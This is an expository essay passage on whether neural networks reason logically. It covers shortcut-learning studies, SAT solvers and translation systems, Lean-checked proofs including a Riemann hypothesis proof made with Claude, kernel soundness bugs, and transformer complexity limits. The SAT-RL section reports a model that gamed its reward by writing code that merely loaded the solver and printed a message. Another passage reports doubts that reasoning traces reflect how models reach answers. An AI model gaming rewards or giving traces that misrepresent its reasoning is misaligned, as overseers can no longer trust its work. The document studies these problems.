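A model that can write out its steps might do better than BERT, which had to answer in one pass. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested this with the GPT models of the time on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. They describe each solution as a computation graph, with arrows leading to each value from the values it depends on. For example, to multiply 7 by 49, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, plus the carried 6, makes 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the length of the longest path from the original digits to the result. A proof from Horn rules can be drawn as the same kind of graph, starting from the facts.

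They hypothesized that a model solves such a problem by recalling pieces of graphs from its training and stringing them together. If so, it would do well on a new problem made of familiar pieces and badly on one that needs larger or rarer pieces. Multiplication also offers shortcuts. For example, the last digit of 7 × 49 is the last digit of 7 × 9, so it can be found without doing the rest of the calculation.

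GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without special training. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on the written-out steps did not change this. The same thing happened with the grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out which owner, pet and so on belongs to each house. For these, the model trained on about 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes.

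Two findings support the hypothesis more directly. The pieces of the model's solution had appeared in the training data more often when it got a problem right than when it got one wrong, even among pieces of equal depth. And for four-digit by two-digit products, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so those answers can't simply have followed from the steps. The first finding is weaker evidence, because a model that was learning the real method imperfectly would also do best on the parts that appeared most often in its training.

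Dziri and colleagues recommended using transformers for tasks that need only a few steps, but that advice is now badly out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026. The experiments by Dziri and colleagues remain good evidence about what GPT-3 learned from those particular examples.

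### Familiar rules and unfamiliar ones

Horn problems need only one kind of inference, applied repeatedly. *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tried six kinds on four language models, the best of which was GPT-3.5. The researchers put a few worked proofs in the prompt instead of training the models, asked for a new proof, and had a program check every step. They used made-up nouns such as "wumpus" so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training about cats and mammals.

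When the examples showed the right kind of inference, most models could use it reasonably well. When the examples showed only other kinds, the models could still join statements with "and", take them apart, and add an alternative with "or". They could not produce a proof by cases or a proof by contradiction in the required form, though GPT-3.5 sometimes reached the same conclusion by a different rule. Both kinds of proof require supposing something for the sake of argument and seeing what follows. Such reasoning is presumably less common in ordinary text than "all cats are carnivores, so Alex is a carnivore". If so, the result fits the view that models do best at what was most common in their training data.

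The results for larger proofs are harder to interpret. When the models were given examples of depth 2, their accuracy fell as the test proofs went from depth 2 to depth 5. But it fell in mostly the same way when the examples were as deep as the test proofs, so the drop came mainly from deeper proofs being harder for these models, not from the shallow examples. Width, the number of premises in a single step, caused less trouble when the models had to take apart long "and" statements, which are common in ordinary text. Only GPT-3.5 could build statements with more parts than those in the examples.

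The models could often write proofs that combined several kinds of inference after seeing examples of each kind only on its own, and some did better with these simple examples than with examples of combined proofs. This counts against a strict version of the view, because a model that only copied the patterns in its prompt would not do that.

### What sceptics say in 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, still doubts that larger networks alone will become reliable. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need", citing large models' persistent difficulties with symbolic reasoning.

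The hardest result for such critics to explain came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check each step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) makes fun of a 2021 label that described language models as mimics.

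Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. He credits months of guidance from Alpöge, as well as Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else, partly because a 250,000-page proof is hardly elegant. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the proof is about 60,000 pages, which is still far more than anyone will read.

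Marcus is right that people can trust the proof because of Lean. However, a checker that rejects bad steps doesn't explain where so many good ones came from. Alpöge set the direction, but no person wrote the 17.4 million lines of Lean. It is hard to believe that a system that only matched shallow fragments could have produced them, even with a checker to catch its mistakes. Marcus's position holds only in a narrower form, that one can't rely on a model's reasoning where nothing checks it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also attributes the success to testability but expects the same methods to work for anything one can definitely test. Marcus thinks few fields outside mathematics can be tested that way.

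Other sceptics question the reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, calls this text "reasonless intermediate tokens". If this is right, a trace may improve the answer without being the derivation it appears to be. Pavel Izmailov, who teaches at New York University and works with Anthropic's reasoning team, also doubts that current training encourages models to write traces that reflect how they reach their answers. He put the chances at "not very high", according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, NYU's notice about the Quanta essay. His doubt is reasonable because training that rewards only the final answer also strengthens any faulty step that happened to come before a correct one, so a trace that looks like a proof can still contain a shortcut.

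### What one dataset can show

The main reply to this view is that a shortcut learned from one dataset doesn't show what other training could produce. Zhang and colleagues' own results support this, since balancing a single feature in BERT's training data raised its accuracy on the other method's problems by about 11 percentage points at depth 6. They report no evidence that richer training data would fundamentally change what the network learns, but they tried only a few mixtures, with a small network trained on labels without derivations.

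Sean Goedecke, a blogger, makes a similar complaint about a study whose conclusions about reasoning models came from a network that transformed short strings of letters. He thinks such a task is mere computation, whereas real reasoning involves choosing between options and noticing when an approach is wrong, which a model does in ordinary language. He has a point that a toy network can reveal little about a large model. The objection is weaker for Horn rules, because forward chaining never requires choosing between options or backtracking, and a system that can reason in Goedecke's richer sense should be able to do it too.

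## The view that networks should propose and an exact checker should decide

The third view holds that how a network arrives at its answers matters less if an exact program checks them. Solvers are sound but can take impractically long on a hard problem. Networks can often guess a good answer, though with no guarantee that it is correct. Proponents therefore want the network to supply a translation, a plan or a whole proof, and an exact program to decide whether to accept it.

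### How a solver searches

Forward chaining is enough for Horn rules. When premises contain "or" and negation freely, the usual tool is a satisfiability solver, which looks for a case that makes every clause in a list true. A clause is a set of letters, some of them negated, joined by "or". Here are four:

1. not A, or B
2. not B, or C
3. not B, or not C
4. A, or D

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes the cycle that modern solvers repeat. The cycle could go as follows on these clauses.

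| Operation | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The solver guesses a value for one letter | A is true |
| Unit propagation | Clause 1 has only one way left to be true | B is true |
| Unit propagation | Clause 2 has only one way left to be true | C is true |
| Conflict | Clause 3 needs B or C to be false | The guess fails |
| Learned clause | Clauses 2 and 3 can't both hold if B is true | "not B" joins the list |
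| Unit propagation | The solver undoes its guess and starts from "not B" | B is false, so A is false, so D is true |

All four clauses are now true, whatever the value of C. The learned clause follows from clauses 2 and 3, so adding it can't rule out any solution. It is also useful beyond the guess about A, because in a problem with thousands of letters, many different guesses might lead to B, and the solver will never again explore any of them that far.

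The same program can test entailment. The user adds the negation of the conclusion to the list, and the program searches for a solution, which would be a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. To test whether the first three clauses entail "not A", for example, the user adds the clause "A". The solver then reaches the conflict without guessing, which shows that no solution exists and the entailment holds.

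### Where exact programs run into trouble

Solvers handle many large problems quickly, but the effort varies widely. Zhang, Chen and Chen ran a solver on random problems with 75 letters and three letters per clause. It made the most decisions at about 4.26 clauses per letter, where problems switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. With far fewer clauses it found a solution in few decisions, and with far more it reached contradictions early.

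Some problems are much harder for solvers than random ones, although a person can see the answer at once. One example is the pigeonhole principle. If there are 21 pigeons and only 20 holes, a person can tell by counting that the pigeons can't each have their own hole. As a satisfiability problem, this has 420 letters, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 4,221 clauses, which require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid any two to share. When a solver reports that there is no solution, its learned clauses amount to a proof in a system called resolution, whose only rule combines two clauses by cancelling a letter that one contains and the other negates. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. Roughly speaking, a clause can only mention particular pigeons in particular holes, so a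 proof has to work through a vast number of partial arrangements.

Systems that allow new definitions can express the counting argument, and their proofs of the same fact are short. This supports dividing the work, because an exact program can easily check a useful definition but has no general method for finding one.

First-order logic, which can make statements about "every" and "some" member of an unlimited collection, has a more basic limit. Take the fact "Ann is a person", the rule "if someone is a person, so is their mother", and the query "Bob is a person". Forward chaining derives that Ann's mother is a person, then her mother's mother, and so on forever, without reaching Bob or running out of new facts. A cleverer program could spot the pattern here and conclude that the query doesn't follow, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognize every query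 that doesn't follow.

Turing reasoned that one can describe any computer program in first-order premises, so that a certain conclusion follows exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure that always correctly decided what follows could then predict whether any program will stop. But someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, so no such procedure can exist. First-order logic does have complete search methods, which will eventually find a proof if there is one but may run forever if there isn't.

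Exact programs also need somebody to write the problem down formally. Zhang, Chen and Chen say this means choosing what the letters stand for, checking that the clauses capture the intended meaning, and finding subtle mistakes in them. They think this work is a large part of why people take such problems to language models instead. But when they gave 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, more than 2,700 formulas with three letters per clause, they found the models' abilities very limited beyond 25 letters. Many of the models scored well on some sets by calling almost every formula satisfiable.

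### Translating for a solver

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, popularised this division of labour for problems in English. In Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, a language model translates the problem for a solver. If the solver can't parse the translation, the model gets the error message and tries again. Across five sets of logic problems, using the solver improved accuracy by an average of 39.2 per cent over the same model's direct answers, and by 18.4 per cent over its answers when it wrote out its reasoning.

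LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, used a prover for first-order logic. On ProofWriter, whose problems a program generates from templates, GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher with LINC than with a reasoning trace. On FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more natural English, the two methods did about equally well. Both experiments used the same prover, so the results probably differed because FOLIO is harder to translate.

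Olausson and colleagues found that translations often left out something a reader takes for granted, or used symbols that broke the link between two sentences. Suppose the premises are "Anyone who signs is bound" and "Maria signed on Tuesday". If the model uses one symbol for "signs" in the first premise and a different symbol for "signs on a day" in the second, the prover cannot connect them and will report that nothing follows about Maria, without giving an error message.

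Newer work trains models to translate problems into formulas faithfully. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, on puzzles from SATBench. A language model had written each puzzle by turning a list of clauses into a story with constraints. Since the original clauses were available, a solver could check whether the trained model's formula was equivalent to the original by searching for a case in which one was true and the other false. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for an equivalent formula, with small bonuses for correct formatting and working code. It lost slightly more than 1 point for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", which discouraged guessing.

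| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Right answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No points for equivalence | 91.2% | 80.6% |

Without the points for equivalence, the model sometimes collected the bonus for working code by writing a program that loaded the solver and printed a message. The gap between the columns shows that, in the second row, the model got the right answer without the right formula on at least 10.6 per cent of the problems, and on at least 3.2 per cent even with the full method. This is easy enough when the only answers are "yes" and "no". A solver's guarantee applies only to the formula it receives, so in those cases it did not guarantee the answer to the puzzle.

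Much larger models came close on the same test, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 93.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0 per cent. On a separate collection of 1,901 puzzles of other kinds, the training raised Qwen's score from 33.9 to 59.9 per cent, well below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5 per cent. Training with the solver therefore makes a small model competitive on problems like those it trained on, but it doesn't replace general ability. The method is also hard to extend to contracts or policies, which don't come with a correct list of clauses to check against.

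### Critics outside the model

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made a broader argument for outside checks. They were studying planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They argued that language models are good at producing plausible candidates but can't be relied on to tell good ones from bad ones. In their experiments, asking GPT-4 to criticise its own plans could make the results worse, because it rejected correct plans and accepted faulty ones.

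The LLM-Modulo proposal puts the model in a loop with a set of critics, most of them ordinary programs. One critic might check that every action in a plan is possible at its step, and another that the plan stays within a budget. The system collects the faults they find into a new prompt, the model revises its plan, and the loop continues until every critic accepts it. If the critics are sound, any plan they all accept is sound too, even if the model is unreliable.

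However, the critics can't supply a good plan if the model never proposes one. With this kind of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the same kind of problem by renaming the objects and actions, it solved only about 10 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the argument for critics applies to any model that is sometimes wrong, though it matters less as errors become rarer.

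### Proofs that a computer has checked

This arrangement has worked best in mathematics, because a single proof assistant can check proofs from any branch of the subject. The most striking case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which consists of 175,187 files and was released without a human-readable paper. Experts would ordinarily have needed months or years to referee an argument of this length, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later.

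The certificate depends on four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called nanoda took under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

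Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite a very long proof in Lean. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The original proof took about 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. The agents rewrote it in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

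*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports many small mistakes in the published arguments, such as errors in tables and missing conditions. It also reports 34 deviations that were more noteworthy and had to be resolved. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team took a different route to avoid the faulty argument. So an exact checker can catch mistakes that human referees missed, as well as those made by networks. But a rejected step only shows where an argument fails, and the agents and the people directing them still had to find the repair.

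### Why nobody has to trust the author

Finding a proof and checking one are very different tasks. In the small example with facts A and B, a proof of E could be a list of three lines:

1. C, from A and B, by the rule "A and B gives C"
2. D, from C, by the rule "C gives D"
3. E, from D and A, by the rule "D and A gives E"

A program checks the proof line by line. For each line, it confirms that the rule is among the premises and that each of the rule's conditions is either a fact or the conclusion of an earlier line. It never has to search or choose. If the proof had included the line "E, from C, by the rule 'C gives E'", the program would have rejected it because that rule is not among the premises. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a mathematician, produced by a language model or generated at random.

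Lean works on the same principle, with a much richer logic. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof must pass through a small trusted component called the kernel. As long as the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the software, including the tools that help people write proofs and the AI agents that use them, can't make Lean accept a false statement as a theorem, though they may prevent a proof from going through.

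The idea of a kernel is about half a century old. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, credits it to Robin Milner, who designed a programming language in which only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". The kernel offers one function for each rule of inference. For instance, one function might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B". The rest of the program can make theorems only by calling these functions.

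In Milner's design, the program can discard the steps of a proof once it has the theorem. Lean keeps them, so other people can verify the complete proof with their own checkers. For the Riemann hypothesis, this record takes up more than 61 gigabytes, and Paulson considers such records a needless burden.

### What a checked proof leaves open

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean refers to all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

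People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem applies only to numbers that meet some condition, and an error in the condition means that no number meets it, the theorem is true and has a trivial proof, which any kernel will accept.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is safe by this standard. It is two lines long, and Loeffler and Stoll published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted it to fit. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* reports that an early version failed to exclude the number 1, where zeta has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one at 1. If that value had been 0,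 the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but it took two mathematicians, Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to notice it.

The statement of the theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks that by far the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence, because a wrong definition would probably leave some group off the list and make the theorem false. It isn't conclusive, because a definition that covered too much would make the theorem easier to prove.

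A paper can include Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

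A checker also can't verify that the premises are true. This hardly matters for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, but it matters a great deal when A means "the applicant has signed". If the signature is forged, the three-line proof of E is still valid, but E may be false. In law, medicine or business, people probably disagree about such facts more often than about what follows from them.

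The kernel itself may be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and, from that, any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

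The false proof had also passed a second checker, a week-old version of nanoda. A few days later, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura replies in effect that getting the proof past both programs took two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. When an OpenAI researcher then used an AI system to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one he found. De Moura's argument is stronger, because a second checker makes a false proof much harder to construct, though not impossible.

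Lean's developers have since proved that a checker is correct. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent with set theory (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Users still have to trust set theory and the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To reduce the second risk, the developers made another version in a different programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Errors are now more likely to come from a statement nobody has read carefully than from a fault in the kernel.

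Finally, a checked proof may leave people with little idea of why the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to one such proof, written with the help of several AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler assumptions but doesn't yet prove any of them in terms that a number theorist could follow. Rubinstein ran the Lean proof through its checks himself and it passed them all, so he could be certain of the result even though his explanation still had many gaps.

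### What the network did and what the checker did

These successes could be evidence that networks reason well or that they need a checker. Sceptics prefer the second reading, but Lean can only discard bad steps. A proof with 100 steps and just two options at each would have more than 10³⁰ possible versions, far too many to try, so the good choices must have come from the agents and the people who guided them.

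The human contribution differed between the cases. For the finite simple groups, the overall argument already existed, and the agents filled in its details and helped repair its faults. This is better evidence of their ability to sustain long deductions than of their originality. For the Riemann hypothesis, the argument was new, but an expert had spent months steering the work. Expert guidance is evidently not always necessary, however. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted this work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

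The OpenAI papers also give some idea of what happens without a checker. By mid-November, three of those without Lean code had been withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches immediately. Three out of several hundred is a small number, which suggests that the models were usually right without formal checking. But only a few weeks had passed, and other errors may have gone unnoticed.

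None of this shows how reliable the networks' individual steps were. A finished Lean proof contains only the steps that the kernel accepted, so a system that gets nine steps in ten wrong could in principle produce the same file as one that never makes a mistake, given enough time to retry. The first reading is therefore right about how the proofs are found, and the second is right about why they are certain. The network and checker together form a sound procedure, even if the network alone is not.

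The network and checker do not form a complete system, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Sometimes the network can get around this by proposing a counterexample. In the small example without the fact B, it could propose the case in which only A is true, and the checker could confirm at once that E does not follow. In first-order logic, however, the only counterexamples may be infinite, and there may be no finite description of one that a program can check. The network can then search indefinitely without producing anything for the checker to verify.

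## Whether the architecture limits how deep a network can reason

A network that answers directly, without writing out its steps, must reach its answer in a fixed number of layers, whereas forward chaining runs for as many rounds as a problem needs. Several theorems describe what a transformer with the best possible weights could compute under this restriction.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

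The theorems compare transformers with circuits, which are made of gates. Each gate takes some bits (zeros and ones) as input and outputs one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on different paths can run at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallelism.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. With a threshold of 3 and the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, it outputs 1, because four of them are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of threshold and NOT gates can solve it at a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. Even with fixed depth, such circuits can sort lists and multiply long numbers.

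Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision means that the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of a million tokens allows about 20 bits, or a fixed multiple of that. Earlier proofs that transformers can perform any computation had assumed unlimited precision. In the newer proof, a threshold circuit of fixed depth does the arithmetic of one layer for all tokens at once, so a transformer with 12 layers needs 12 such circuits in a row, whatever the length of the text.

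*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from August, reports that transformers with large enough vectors can solve every problem in TC0, so the bound can hardly be lowered. If the precision doesn't grow, transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but cannot decide whether most of their inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the way transformers process all the tokens in parallel, which makes them practical to train on enormous amounts of text. They suspect that any equally parallel architecture has similar limits. Recurrent networks, an older design, read one token at a time and carry a state forward. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with a single nonlinear layer can follow chains of links in an input of any length, if each item leads to at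 most one other and the links come in a convenient order. Most researchers think this problem lies outside TC0. The limit therefore comes from parallel processing and doesn't apply to all neural networks.

### Joining links in parallel

A network may be able to make some deductions that have more steps than it has layers, because rules can be combined. For example, given the fact A and a chain of eight rules, "A gives B", "B gives C" and so on up to "H gives I", forward chaining needs eight rounds to reach I. Joining neighbouring rules in pairs produces "A gives I" in three rounds, and applying that rule to A then gives I.

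| Round | Rules after joining |
|---|---|
| 1 | A gives C, C gives E, E gives G, G gives I |
| 2 | A gives E, E gives I |
| 3 | A gives I |

Each round doubles the length of the links, so a chain of 1,000 rules takes 10 rounds and a chain of a million takes 20. No known method needs far fewer rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) discusses a conjecture that parallel methods of a certain kind always need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. If it is true, even a single-premise chain, if long enough, would need more layers than any fixed number, though the number needed would grow very slowly.

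In a real problem the rules are in no particular order, and many lead nowhere useful. The method therefore keeps a table with an entry for every pair of letters, which records whether the first leads to the second within a certain number of steps. To update the entry for A and I, it looks for any letter that A leads to and that leads to I. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can do this with two layers per round plus 18 other layers. By their count, 32 layers are enough for problems with 128 letters, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion letters.

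They call the second limit "practically unbounded", but that is true only of the number of layers. The construction also needs one blank token as working space for every combination of three letters, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 letters and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Memory would therefore limit the number of letters long before the number of layers did.

### Why a second premise matters

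Joining rules works badly when they have several conditions. "A and B gives C" and "C and D gives E" combine into "A and B and D gives E", which has three conditions, and further joins add more. With 30 letters, the table has 900 entries if each rule has a single condition, but if rules can have any set of conditions, there are over a billion possible sets for each conclusion.

A cleverer shortcut might still exist, but there is strong evidence against it. P is the class of problems a program can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Deciding what follows from Horn rules is in P because forward chaining is fast enough. This problem is also P-complete, which means a simple translation turns any other problem in P into one about Horn rules.

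The translation works because circuits can compute anything that a program running in such a time can compute, and Horn rules can describe a circuit gate by gate. For an AND gate with inputs p and q and output r, the rules are "if p and q are on, then r is on", "if p is off, then r is off" and "if q is off, then r is off". The facts are which of the circuit's inputs are on and which are off. Forward chaining then derives the value of every gate, and the query is whether the last gate is on.

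If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could decide what follows from every set of Horn rules, TC0 would contain everything in P, and every polynomial-time computation could be done in a fixed number of parallel steps. Hardly anybody believes this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as an open question, so the limit on transformers depends on an unproved assumption. Under a similar assumption, letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length isn't enough either. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such transformers can decide Horn problems in general only if P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

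The difficulty comes from deep proofs, not from large numbers of rules. If no proof is deeper than 10, ten rounds of forward chaining are enough for any number of rules, and a fixed number of layers can carry them out.

### Where a three-layer network fails

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, tested how many steps a small transformer can follow by joining pairs. Each problem listed pairs of numbers in scrambled order, such as 2 → 3 and 1 → 2, and gave a starting number. The network had to say at once where that number led after a given number of steps. None of the test pairs had appeared in training, so the network could not rely on remembered pairs.

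The analysis assumes that tokens exchange information only when they are adjacent or share a number. Under this assumption, a network with L layers can always perform 2^(L−1) − 1 steps, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 when the pairs come in a favourable order. With three layers, that is 3 steps in any order and 4 in a favourable one.

| Steps required | Predicted for three layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
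| 3 | Works in any order | Perfect or nearly so |
| 4 | Works only in some orders | 46.1% |
| 5 | Fails in every order | 25.1% |

The order matters because each token in this kind of transformer can take in information only from earlier tokens. Suppose the links are "A gives B", "B gives C", "C gives D" and "D gives E", and the text ends with the starting letter A. The three layers then work as follows.

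1. Within each link, the second letter picks up the first, so its vector now holds the whole link.
2. The A at the end picks up B from "A gives B". At the same time, each link picks up any earlier links that share a letter with it. If "C gives D" comes after both "B gives C" and "D gives E", its vector now covers everything from B to E.
3. The final token, which holds A and B, matches that vector through the letter B and picks up E.

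If "C gives D" comes before either of the other two, no vector holds both B and E after the second layer, and the answer can't reach the end of the text in time. Three steps only require a vector that holds both B and D. Whichever of "B gives C" and "C gives D" comes later can combine with the other, so every order works. Five steps would require the network to join four links in the second layer, but it can join at most three.

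The results fit this account well. On 4-step problems, the network scored about 90 per cent when the third link came after the second and fourth, and about 20 per cent otherwise. In a random order, the third link comes last of the three a third of the time, so the average would be about 43 per cent, which is close to the reported score. The training curves in the appendix level off somewhat lower, at 35 to 40 per cent. The drop from three steps to four would be weak evidence on its own, because the researchers trained a separate network for each number of steps and longer problems may just be harder to learn.

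A two-layer network scored 8.4 per cent on 2-step problems, which Tian and colleagues regard as about chance. The three-layer network scored 20 or 25 per cent where it failed, which suggests that it was not purely guessing and could at least rule out some of the numbers.

Joining also requires larger vectors. The three-layer network scored 99.6 per cent on 3-step problems with vectors of 512 numbers but only 11.9 per cent with vectors of 128. A four-layer network, which has enough layers to take the steps one at a time, scored close to 100 per cent with vectors of 128.

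### What a written trace adds

A reasoning trace gets around the limit because the network runs through its layers again for each token it writes. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token can record the value of one gate, and the transformer uses attention to look up the inputs to the next gate.

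How much a trace adds depends on how its length grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and Li and colleagues gave a more precise result for very short traces. The table shows these results as described in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and the 2025 work on added layers.

| What grows with the input | Amount for 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can decide |
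|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Trace, with the logarithm | About 10 written tokens | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Trace, in proportion | About 1,000 written tokens | All regular languages, and some harder problems |
| Trace, with a fixed power | A million written tokens, if the power is 2 | Everything in P, including all Horn problems |
| Layers, with the logarithm | About 10 repeats of a block of layers | All regular languages and single-premise chains |

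A trace of logarithmic length adds no computational power because there are few enough possible traces for a parallel circuit to try them all at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, have only 1,024 combinations. The circuit keeps the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written at that point.

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem solvable by reading the input once and remembering only the current state, out of a fixed number of states. Tracking five cups while somebody swaps them is a problem of this kind, and its states are the 120 possible arrangements. A trace as long as the input can record the arrangement after every swap. Without a trace, no fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length, again under a standard assumption about complexity classes.

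With polynomially many written tokens, the transformer can decide exactly the problems in P. In the proof, it imitates a general-purpose computer one step per token, using a slightly idealised form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical. Horn problems need not take that many, though, because one pass can compare every rule with the conclusions written so far. A trace that adds one new letter at a time therefore needs at most one conclusion per letter.

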